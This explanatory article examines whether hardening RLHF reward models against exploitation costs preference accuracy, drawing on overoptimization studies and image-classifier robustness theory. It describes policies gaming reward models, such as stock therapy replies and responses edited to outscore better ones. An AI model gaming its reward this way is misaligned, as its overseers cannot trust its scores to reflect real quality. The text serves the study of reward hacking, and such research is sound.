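# Tradeoff between preference accuracy and exploitability in reward models

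## How a reward model can be accurate and still exploitable

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements, so that the responses people prefer tend to get higher scores, and then use those scores to train a language model, which researchers call the policy. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the reward model's scores in place of human ratings because a training run produces far more responses than people could read.

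A policy trained for long enough against a reward model often learns to give bad responses that score well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at the AI company Anthropic, where many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

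Developers harden a reward model by changing its data, loss or weights so that a policy has less to exploit. It is an open question whether hardening also makes the reward model agree less often with the people whose preferences it should predict, much as image classifiers trained to withstand attack often lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Preference accuracy is the share of labelled response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Exploitability is how far a policy can raise its score without a matching gain in true quality. The two measures depend on different sets of responses, so a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other.

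### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models are trained on human comparisons of responses. In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. On a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The first batch of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred the second answer. Most pairs are less clear-cut, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

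To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

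loss = log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred)))

A pair scored in the right order with a two-point gap adds 0.13 to this loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair scored in the wrong order with a two-point gap adds 2.13. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. The loss also covers only responses that appear in the comparisons. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, so it can score any text, including text unlike anything in the comparisons. Its score for such text depends on how its learned features happen to generalize.

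### Preference accuracy

A reward model that guesses at random has a preference accuracy of 50%, and the highest achievable accuracy depends on the labels. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) notes that on older test sets, drawn from crowdworkers' raw choices, this limit is somewhere between 60% and 70% because annotators often disagree with one another. The paper's own public test set pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response that people have verified, often with a subtle but checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the code.

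Preference accuracy counts every pair once and ignores the size of the score difference, so a reward model that misorders a pair by a tiny margin loses as much accuracy as one that misorders it by ten points. The responses also come from a fixed collection, the test distribution, assembled before the policy existed.

### What the policy maximizes

Policy training uses the scores in another way. Let π0 be the starting model and π the policy. Developers look for the π that maximizes

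average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π0)

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π itself produces. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average of log(π(y | x) / π0(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models coincide, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model rarely gave. The coefficient λ sets the price of drifting. Bai and colleagues used a λ of only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

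This problem has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealized form of reinforcement learning:

π(y | x) is proportional to π0(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / λ)

Because of the exponential, when λ is 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model gives a flawed response once in 10,000 tries, and that response scores one point above all the others, it becomes the policy's most common answer. The distribution of responses from an optimized policy, called the policy-induced distribution, therefore concentrates near the top of the reward model's scale, where the comparisons contain few examples.

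Best-of-n does something similar without any training. It samples n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Overoptimization and the gold-reward design

Overoptimization means training or selecting against a reward model past the point where true quality stops rising. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the training reward usually keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, while scores on other tests peak and then decline.

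Bai and colleagues found an early sign of exploitation without collecting new human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while scoring them with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, and the gap widened. Part of the reward was evidently specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, because two models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices can share flaws that don't produce a gap between their scores.

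*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes with optimization against a reward model. This takes a very large number of ratings, which would cost too much to collect from humans, so the OpenAI researchers used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized against each small model and measured the gold reward at every stage, at almost no cost.

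The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), so a smaller β lets a policy move further from its starting point before quality drops. β shrank steadily as reward models grew. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held at n = 60,000.

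Random error in the scores cannot produce such a fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. A response with score s then has an expected quality of

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

which is less than s but rises with s for ever. Gao and colleagues put the decline down mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is better, and the score goes on rising with length well after the quality has stopped. A KL penalty did not cure this in their experiments. It changed where a run ended up, much as stopping early would, and gave no more gold reward for a given divergence, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

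Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n up to 8,192. They varied the amount of training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. Ordinary data collection therefore raises it only slowly, which is one reason to try hardening instead.

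Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the distance between a reward model and the source of its labels. Where the labels differ from what people want, the gold reward differs in the same way.

### Measures of exploitability

Experiments on hardening use four measures.

- Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker finds a response that wrongly scores high. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count a success when the reward model scores one response above another and the gold reward has them the other way round. Under their stricter rule, the response must score above the starting model's average on the reward model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below it on the gold reward. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edit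 a rejected response step by step until it outscores the preferred one. They allow 512 steps, and with that budget three kinds of edit succeed 93% to 99% of the time against an ordinary reward model, so they also report how many steps an attack needs.
- The gap between reward-model score and gold reward shows how much of a policy's apparent gain is illusory. Both scores have to be on a common scale, which is why Gao and colleagues shift each one so that the starting model averages zero.
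- Training steps before quality falls is the measure that Bukharin and colleagues considered the only reliable one available before their own attack. In their gold-reward experiments an ordinary run was at its best after 50 steps. The number depends on the learning rate and the KL penalty, so it can rank reward models within one set-up and means little across two.
- Final policy quality is the gold reward of the finished policy, or its win rate with human raters or a judge model. Tamber and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Flash compare policies on 1,774 prompts, showing it each pair of responses in both orders.

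Low exploitability has no value by itself. A policy cannot exploit a reward model that gives every response the same score, but it cannot learn anything from that model either. The quality of the final policy depends on both accuracy and exploitability, so measuring it does not show whether an improvement came from fewer exploits or from a better ranking of ordinary responses.

### A flaw in one response out of a thousand

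A rare error can barely affect a reward model's accuracy and still make the model easy to exploit. Suppose that one in every 1,000 responses from the starting model is bad, and that the reward model scores these bad responses above all others. A test pair of two random responses contains a bad one with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. The reward model gets those pairs wrong, so fixing the error completely would raise its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n selects a bad response whenever its n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n, or about 63% for n = 1,000.

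| n | KL divergence from the starting model | Chance that best-of-n returns the flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 99.3% |

Suppose the repair also lowers accuracy on all the other pairs from 80% to 79%. In the noise model above, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between score and quality, and 79% to a correlation of 0.79. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The response that best-of-1,000 keeps therefore has an expected quality of 0.81 × 3.24 = 2.62 standard deviations above the average response at 80% accuracy and 2.56 at 79%, a drop of 0.06.

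If the bad response lies three standard deviations below average, best-of-1,000 with the unrepaired model has an expected quality of 0.63 × (−3) + 0.37 × 2.62, or about −0.9, which is worse than taking a single response at random. The repair raises this to 2.56 but lowers accuracy over all pairs from 79.8% to 79.0%, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would reject it. The same developer would accept a change that added a point of ordinary accuracy but introduced a new flaw of this kind.

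The example overstates the benefit of hardening in two ways. First, it assumes that the repair removes the only flaw. If a second flaw occurs at the same rate, best-of-1,000 still encounters it 63% of the time, and the repair has still lowered accuracy. Second, it spreads the lost point of accuracy evenly over all pairs. If accuracy falls among the very best responses, where selection takes place, the resulting loss exceeds the example's 0.06.

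### How much a difference of one point means

In a test set of 3,000 random pairs, only about six would contain the flawed response. Changes of that size vanish in sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. An accuracy p on n pairs then has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

The four main sections of RewardBench contain 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 pairs, for a total of 2,985. Across all pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.73 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 points. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.55 points. Scores on single sections are much noisier, with a standard error of 2.1 points at 80% accuracy on the 358 chat pairs.

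Comparing two reward models on the same pairs removes some of the noise, because many pairs are easy for both models or hard for both. If exactly one of the two is right on a share q of the n pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly sqrt(q/n). Suppose a reward model and its hardened version are compared on 3,000 pairs. If q is 5%, the standard error is 0.4 points, and a one-point drop would be fairly good evidence of a real loss of accuracy. If q is 15%, it is 0.7 points, and the same drop could easily be chance. When a paper reports only the two accuracies, q is unknown, so a one-point difference on 3,000 pairs is weak evidence by itself. These formulas also leave out the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

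### Three ways to harden a reward model

Most methods for making reward models harder to exploit add training data. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, train a second policy to find responses that their reward model overrates. They add about 1,000 of these to the training set as the rejected responses in new preference pairs, then retrain the reward model from scratch with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

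Developers can also add terms to the loss. Tamber and colleagues slightly damage a copy of each training response, for instance by swapping words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and add a penalty whenever the reward model scores the copy higher than the original. The penalty's weight determines how strongly the method hardens the model.

The remaining approach edits a trained reward model without retraining it. In most reward models, the last step computes a weighted sum, score = w · h, where h is the model's internal representation of the response, a long list of numbers, and w is a list of learned weights. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collects pairs in which a flawed response outscored a sound one and averages the difference in h for each type of flaw, which gives one direction per type. It then subtracts from w the part that lies along those directions.

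Across eight reward models, the HARVE edit raised accuracy by an average of 21.1 points on the types of flaw it targeted and 2.4 points on RM-Bench, a more general test. On the types it did not target, five models scored higher and three scored lower, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Each of those scores is based on about 700 pairs and has a standard error of more than a point, so it is unclear whether the edit harmed those three models. All of these figures measure accuracy on fixed pairs, many of which include a flawed response that a language model was asked to write, and a policy under optimization may find other kinds of flaws.

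## The robustness–accuracy tradeoff in image classifiers

Researchers studied whether making a model robust reduces its accuracy in image classifiers before they studied it in reward models. An image classifier can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify it after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. The usual defence is adversarial training, which at every step searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

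Standard accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy when an adversary may alter each input within set limits, usually by changing each pixel's value by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary may leave an input unchanged.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% against changes of up to 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%. Mixing ordinary images into every adversarial training batch raised standard accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by about four. The loss of standard accuracy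 depended on the size of the changes and on the task. With a limit of 2/255, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.6 points, and on MNIST's handwritten digits it did not fall with a limit of 0.1.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues then constructed a problem in which no classifier can do well on both measures. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two kinds of feature:

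- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

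An adversary that can move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which changes its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero. The strong feature only takes the values 1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

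The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the two kinds of feature. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most

δp/(1 − p)

The proof is short. Let u be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

standard error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

Consider an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature. After the attack its weak features have the distribution of a −1 input, so it looks exactly like an ordinary −1 input with a misleading strong feature. The classifier answers −1 on such inputs except when it errs, so it gets the attacked input right with probability v. In the same way, it gets an attacked input with a wrong strong feature right with probability u. Hence

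accuracy under attack = p·v + (1 − p)·u

Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, and the standard error is at most δ.

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier can get close to this cap by following the weak features on a random 80% of inputs and the strong feature on the other 20%. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so this classifier errs on about 20% × 5% = 1% of inputs. Under attack, it is right on about 20% × 95% = 19% of inputs, where it follows the strong feature and that feature is correct. The cap rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy, so lowering standard accuracy by four points raises the cap by 76 points.

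More training data cannot overcome this bound, which holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The training method determines which end of the tradeoff a classifier reaches. Tsipras and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which the weak features are slightly stronger. They proved that a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, trained to minimize the ordinary loss has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. If it is trained to minimize the adversarial loss instead, it puts no weight on the weak features, and its standard and robust accuracy both equal p.

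### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. In Tsipras's example, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%.

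Zhang and colleagues give a starker example with a single feature between 0 and 1, where the label alternates in stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but a permitted perturbation can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that the split into natural and boundary error holds for every classifier on every problem, so it doesn't show that the two must conflict.

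The split led Zhang and colleagues to a training loss called TRADES:

loss = L(f(x), y) + c · max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the classifier's prediction, L is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The first term rewards correct answers. The second compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for the altered copy that changes it most. This term doesn't use the label, so it moves the decision boundary away from the data whether or not the prediction is right. Penalties that make a reward model score paraphrases alike have the same form, with rewordings in place of pixel changes.

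The weight c sets how much accuracy a developer gives up for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7%, a gain of about four points for each point lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy only to 50.6%, a gain of roughly one point for each point lost. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered standard accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. A developer who wants only moderate robustness may therefore lose little accuracy, and a single experiment at a high weight can make the tradeoff look worse than it is at lower weights.

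### Separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real images don't resemble Tsipras's example, because images from different classes are far apart. They call data r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, where distance is the largest difference in any one pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual ε of 0.031. After three bad examples out of 73,257 are removed from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094, or three times ε.

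For r-separated data, there is a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input from class A is at distance zero from class A and at least 2r from every other class. If an adversary moves it by less than r, it stays within r of class A and more than r from the others, so its classification doesn't change. Tsipras's data are not r-separated, because normal distributions have infinite tails and the two classes overlap.

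This reply is weaker than it looks. Constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, but Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between the images in the datasets. A finite sample from Tsipras's own distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and the adversary needs an ε of only 0.06. A classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on that sample by memorizing it, but the theorem still rules out such a classifier for new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

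Yang and colleagues' own networks also still lost accuracy when trained for robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 93.8% standard accuracy and adversarial training 83.5%. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93% of them even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 43.5%. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to poor generalization and suggest better training techniques. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES model from 91.9% to 94.1% standard accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% robust accuracy. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout added 0.2 points to the standard accuracy of their most robust model, which stayed nine points behind ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust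 Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

### Limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer an explanation for the poor generalization. They argue that the tradeoff should vanish with unlimited data, because people don't notice the changes an image adversary makes and are therefore both accurate and robust classifiers. They then ask how training on altered images with correct labels can make a model worse on ordinary ones.

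Their simplest example has three features. The true weights are (1, 0, t), and the model has seen only the input (0, 0, 1). Training picks the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, t). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to (½, ½, t). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by ½. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the model's error increases, even though every label was correct. Enough data to determine all three weights would remove the problem.

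One remedy for the tradeoff is robust self-training. A developer trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label a large pool of unlabelled images, and then runs adversarial training on the original and newly labelled images together. The newly labelled images keep the robust classifier's predictions close to the ordinary classifier's on ordinary images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method removes the tradeoff for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. In that setting, the resulting model's standard error is no higher than with ordinary training, and its robust error equals its standard error.

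For neural networks, it removed part of the accuracy loss. The table lists results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to about 0.031. The networks and attacks differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
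| | TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| | Ordinary, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| | Adversarial, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images also help ordinary training, so a fair comparison uses robust and ordinary models trained on the same data. In that comparison, the accuracy lost to robustness fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

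The evidence on how the amount of training data affects the tradeoff is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when they had few images, mainly on MNIST, and reduced it when they had many. These findings can both be right if the gap first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Min and colleagues derived this pattern in 2020 for adversaries that make small changes, though they checked it only in simulations.

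A defence's effect on standard accuracy also depends on the kind of change it guards against, so a developer can't infer it from the effect of another defence. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained classifiers against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Objects in photographs are often slightly tilted or off-centre, so training against these changes also helps with ordinary pictures.

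### Flexible classifiers and smooth predictors

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded the loss for classifiers that can take any shape. They compared the region where a robust classifier answers "yes" with the region where the best possible ordinary classifier does, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. They proved that this distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the best ordinary classifier has a smooth boundary.

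The bound limits how far the boundary moves. It doesn't give the percentage of accuracy lost, which also depends on how many inputs lie between the boundary's old and new positions. The constant depends on the data and typically grows with the number of features, so the theorem gives no figure for a particular dataset. For a finite training set, the proof requires the number of examples to grow like (1/ε)^(kd), where d is the number of features and k is between 1.5 and 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so with ε = 0.031 this expression has almost 7,000 digits even for the smallest k.

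The main theorem in Tsipras's example covers all classifiers, so a more flexible classifier alone can't resolve the conflict. Morris and colleagues, contrasting their own theorem with earlier results on simple model classes, describe the example as one about linear classifiers, though it only includes a result on them. The two theorems differ in what they assume about the data. Morris and colleagues' 2026 theorem requires continuous probability densities and a label that becomes steadily more predictable away from the boundary on either side. In Tsipras's example, the strong feature takes only two values, and the weak features are so numerous that a tiny shift in each reverses their combined evidence.

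Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, a paper first posted in 2024, gives a general condition under which robustness must cost accuracy. Take any classifier and any input within ε of its decision boundary. Either the classifier is already wrong on that input, or an adversary can make it wrong. It follows that

standard error + robust error ≥ share of inputs within ε of the boundary

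If every nearly optimal classifier has many inputs close to its boundary, no classifier can have both errors near the optimum. Bahmani proves a similar bound for regression, replacing the share of inputs near the boundary with the average squared change in the prediction within ε.

This is consistent with the result on separated classes, because Yang and colleagues describe data for which an accurate and smooth predictor exists, while Bahmani describes what follows when none does. Human vision is good evidence that a smooth predictor can be quite accurate on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks are more accurate than people on some image tests, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of accuracy may depend on those features, which a robust classifier has to give up.

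Pinot and colleagues instead add random noise to each image before classifying it. This limits how much a small change to the image can alter the probability of each answer, so they can bound the gap between standard and robust error. A classifier with a small gap can still be inaccurate, since one that always gives the same answer has no gap. On CIFAR-10 their models had a standard accuracy of about 82%, well below the 92% to 95% listed in the table for ordinary training.

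### Too little sensitivity

In all of these results, a classifier counts as robust if its answer stays the same under every small change to the image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) studies small changes that alter the true label. For example, a short extra stroke can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. A classifier that has learned to ignore changes of that size still answers 1, and the usual test scores this as correct because it keeps the original label.

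Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by hand, within the limits of the usual attacks, until people read them as different digits. A classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness got only 12% of the altered digits right. The guarantee was correct, since it meant only that the classifier's answer wouldn't change. They found that training against ordinary attacks makes this failure worse, and they adapted Tsipras's model to explain it. In the adapted model, some features predict the label well in a dataset but are harder to change than the label itself. A classifier that relies on them will look robust but miss changes that alter the correct label.

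Robustness can therefore reduce accuracy in two ways. In Tsipras's example, the classifier gives up cues that were informative but easy to manipulate, while in Tramèr's it stops responding to differences that determine the right answer. Accuracy on a standard test set may reflect little of the second loss, because such test sets contain few pairs of nearly identical images with different labels.

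### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Early work on language models found that adversarial training could raise accuracy. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that such training had reduced image classifiers' accuracy by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on the larger ImageNet dataset, while several studies of text had reported gains. A language model first turns each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers. FreeLB adds small perturbations to these numbers, adjusts the perturbations over several steps to raise the loss, and updates the model's weights with the average gradient from all the steps.

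On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, the method raised the average score of the model BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains tended to be larger where data were scarce. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, but only from 92.2 to 92.6 on a task with 364,000 question pairs. This fits the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training can help when there are few examples.

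These results are weak evidence about defence against real attacks, because most perturbed embeddings correspond to no actual text and Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, not security. Methods that need less computation may also do as well. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a logical reasoning contest, reports that FreeLB and a simpler penalty for inconsistent predictions produced identical scores, so the team dropped FreeLB to save computation. Researchers have since applied embedding perturbations to reward models.

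### Correctness and style in a reward model

Tsipras's example translates easily to reward models. For a pair of responses, A and B, the label is +1 if people prefer A and −1 if they prefer B. The strong feature is which response is correct. It matches the preference with probability p, which is below 1 because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. The weak features are differences in style, such as length, headings, a confident tone or agreement with the user's opinions. Each weakly predicts the preference, so a reward model trained on the comparisons lowers its loss by using them all. The policy then acts as the adversary by giving wrong answers the style of good ones.

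Suppose that correctness matches the preference in 70% of pairs, and that a reward model reaches a preference accuracy of 80% by also using style. Then δ is 0.2, and the theorem caps the model's accuracy at 0.2 × 0.7/0.3, or about 47%, when an attack makes every style cue favor the wrong response. This is worse than chance. A reward model that ignores style would score 70% with or without the attack. Ignoring style therefore lowers preference accuracy by ten points, and no training method can avoid a loss of that size if the aim is 70% accuracy under attack.

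Two premises of the example fit reward models well. Labels are noisy, as the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers shows, and a language model can change an answer's style without changing its correctness at least as easily as an image adversary can change pixels. A third premise, that the label stays the same when the style changes, is doubtful. If people like headings, adding them to a response changes which response they prefer, and a reward model that ignores headings makes a mistake even without an adversary.

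### A policy is not an image adversary

An image adversary may only make small changes, but a policy can write any response. This makes Tsipras's condition on the size of the attack easy to meet and weakens the replies to Tsipras. A minimum distance between good and bad responses does not protect against a policy that rewrites the whole text. The 2026 bound is useful only when ε is small. Raghunathan's argument that people are robust classifiers relies on changes that nobody notices, but readers notice a rewritten answer and may be misled by it.

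Different answers often deserve different scores, so a developer also has to decide which changes a reward model should ignore. The size of an edit is a poor guide. One wrong digit can ruin a calculation and one missing "not" can reverse medical advice, while a complete paraphrase may change nothing that matters. A reward model trained to ignore small edits could fail in the way that Tramèr and colleagues describe. That failure would lower its accuracy on test pairs like those in RewardBench, where the rejected response may differ from the preferred one by a single bug.

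The largest difference is that a policy leaves the test distribution. Tsipras's proof works because every attacked input looks exactly like an ordinary input with the other label. The classifier can't treat the two differently, so any accuracy it gains on one it loses on the other. Many exploits don't look like ordinary good responses. For example, Anthropic's policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A reward model can learn to score that stock reply lower without changing how it ranks normal answers.

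The theorem therefore implies an unavoidable loss of accuracy only for exploits that closely imitate good responses. For other exploits, any loss must come from how the reward model learns, and Raghunathan's three-feature example shows how that can happen. The roughly 1,000 adversarial pairs that Bukharin and colleagues add to their training set correspond to the extra input in that example. Even if every pair is labeled correctly, training on them can shift the scores of ordinary responses in the wrong direction. If this is the main cause, the loss should shrink as developers add ordinary preference data. A counterpart of robust self-training might reduce it further, in which the original reward model labels many ordinary pairs and the hardened model also trains on those labels.

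Preference labels are also comparisons, so a cue that both responses share cancels out. A test whose pairs contain equally long responses therefore can't measure how much a reward model favours length. Robust accuracy, like preference accuracy, ignores the size of an error, so two reward models with the same robust accuracy can differ greatly in exploitability.

Label noise matters more for reward models than for image classifiers. Under the second part of Bahmani's bound, standard error and robust error add up to at least the rate at which two independent labels for the same input disagree. If the 63% agreement at Anthropic is typical of two independent labellers, that sum is at least 37%. This floor applies even when the adversary can do nothing, so hardening doesn't cause it. Some of the noise may be systematic. If annotators chose a wrong answer because it was long and confident, a reward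 model that has learned to ignore length and confidence will disagree with them, and its measured preference accuracy will fall even though it ranks the answers better.

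## Two loss terms with opposite effects on accuracy

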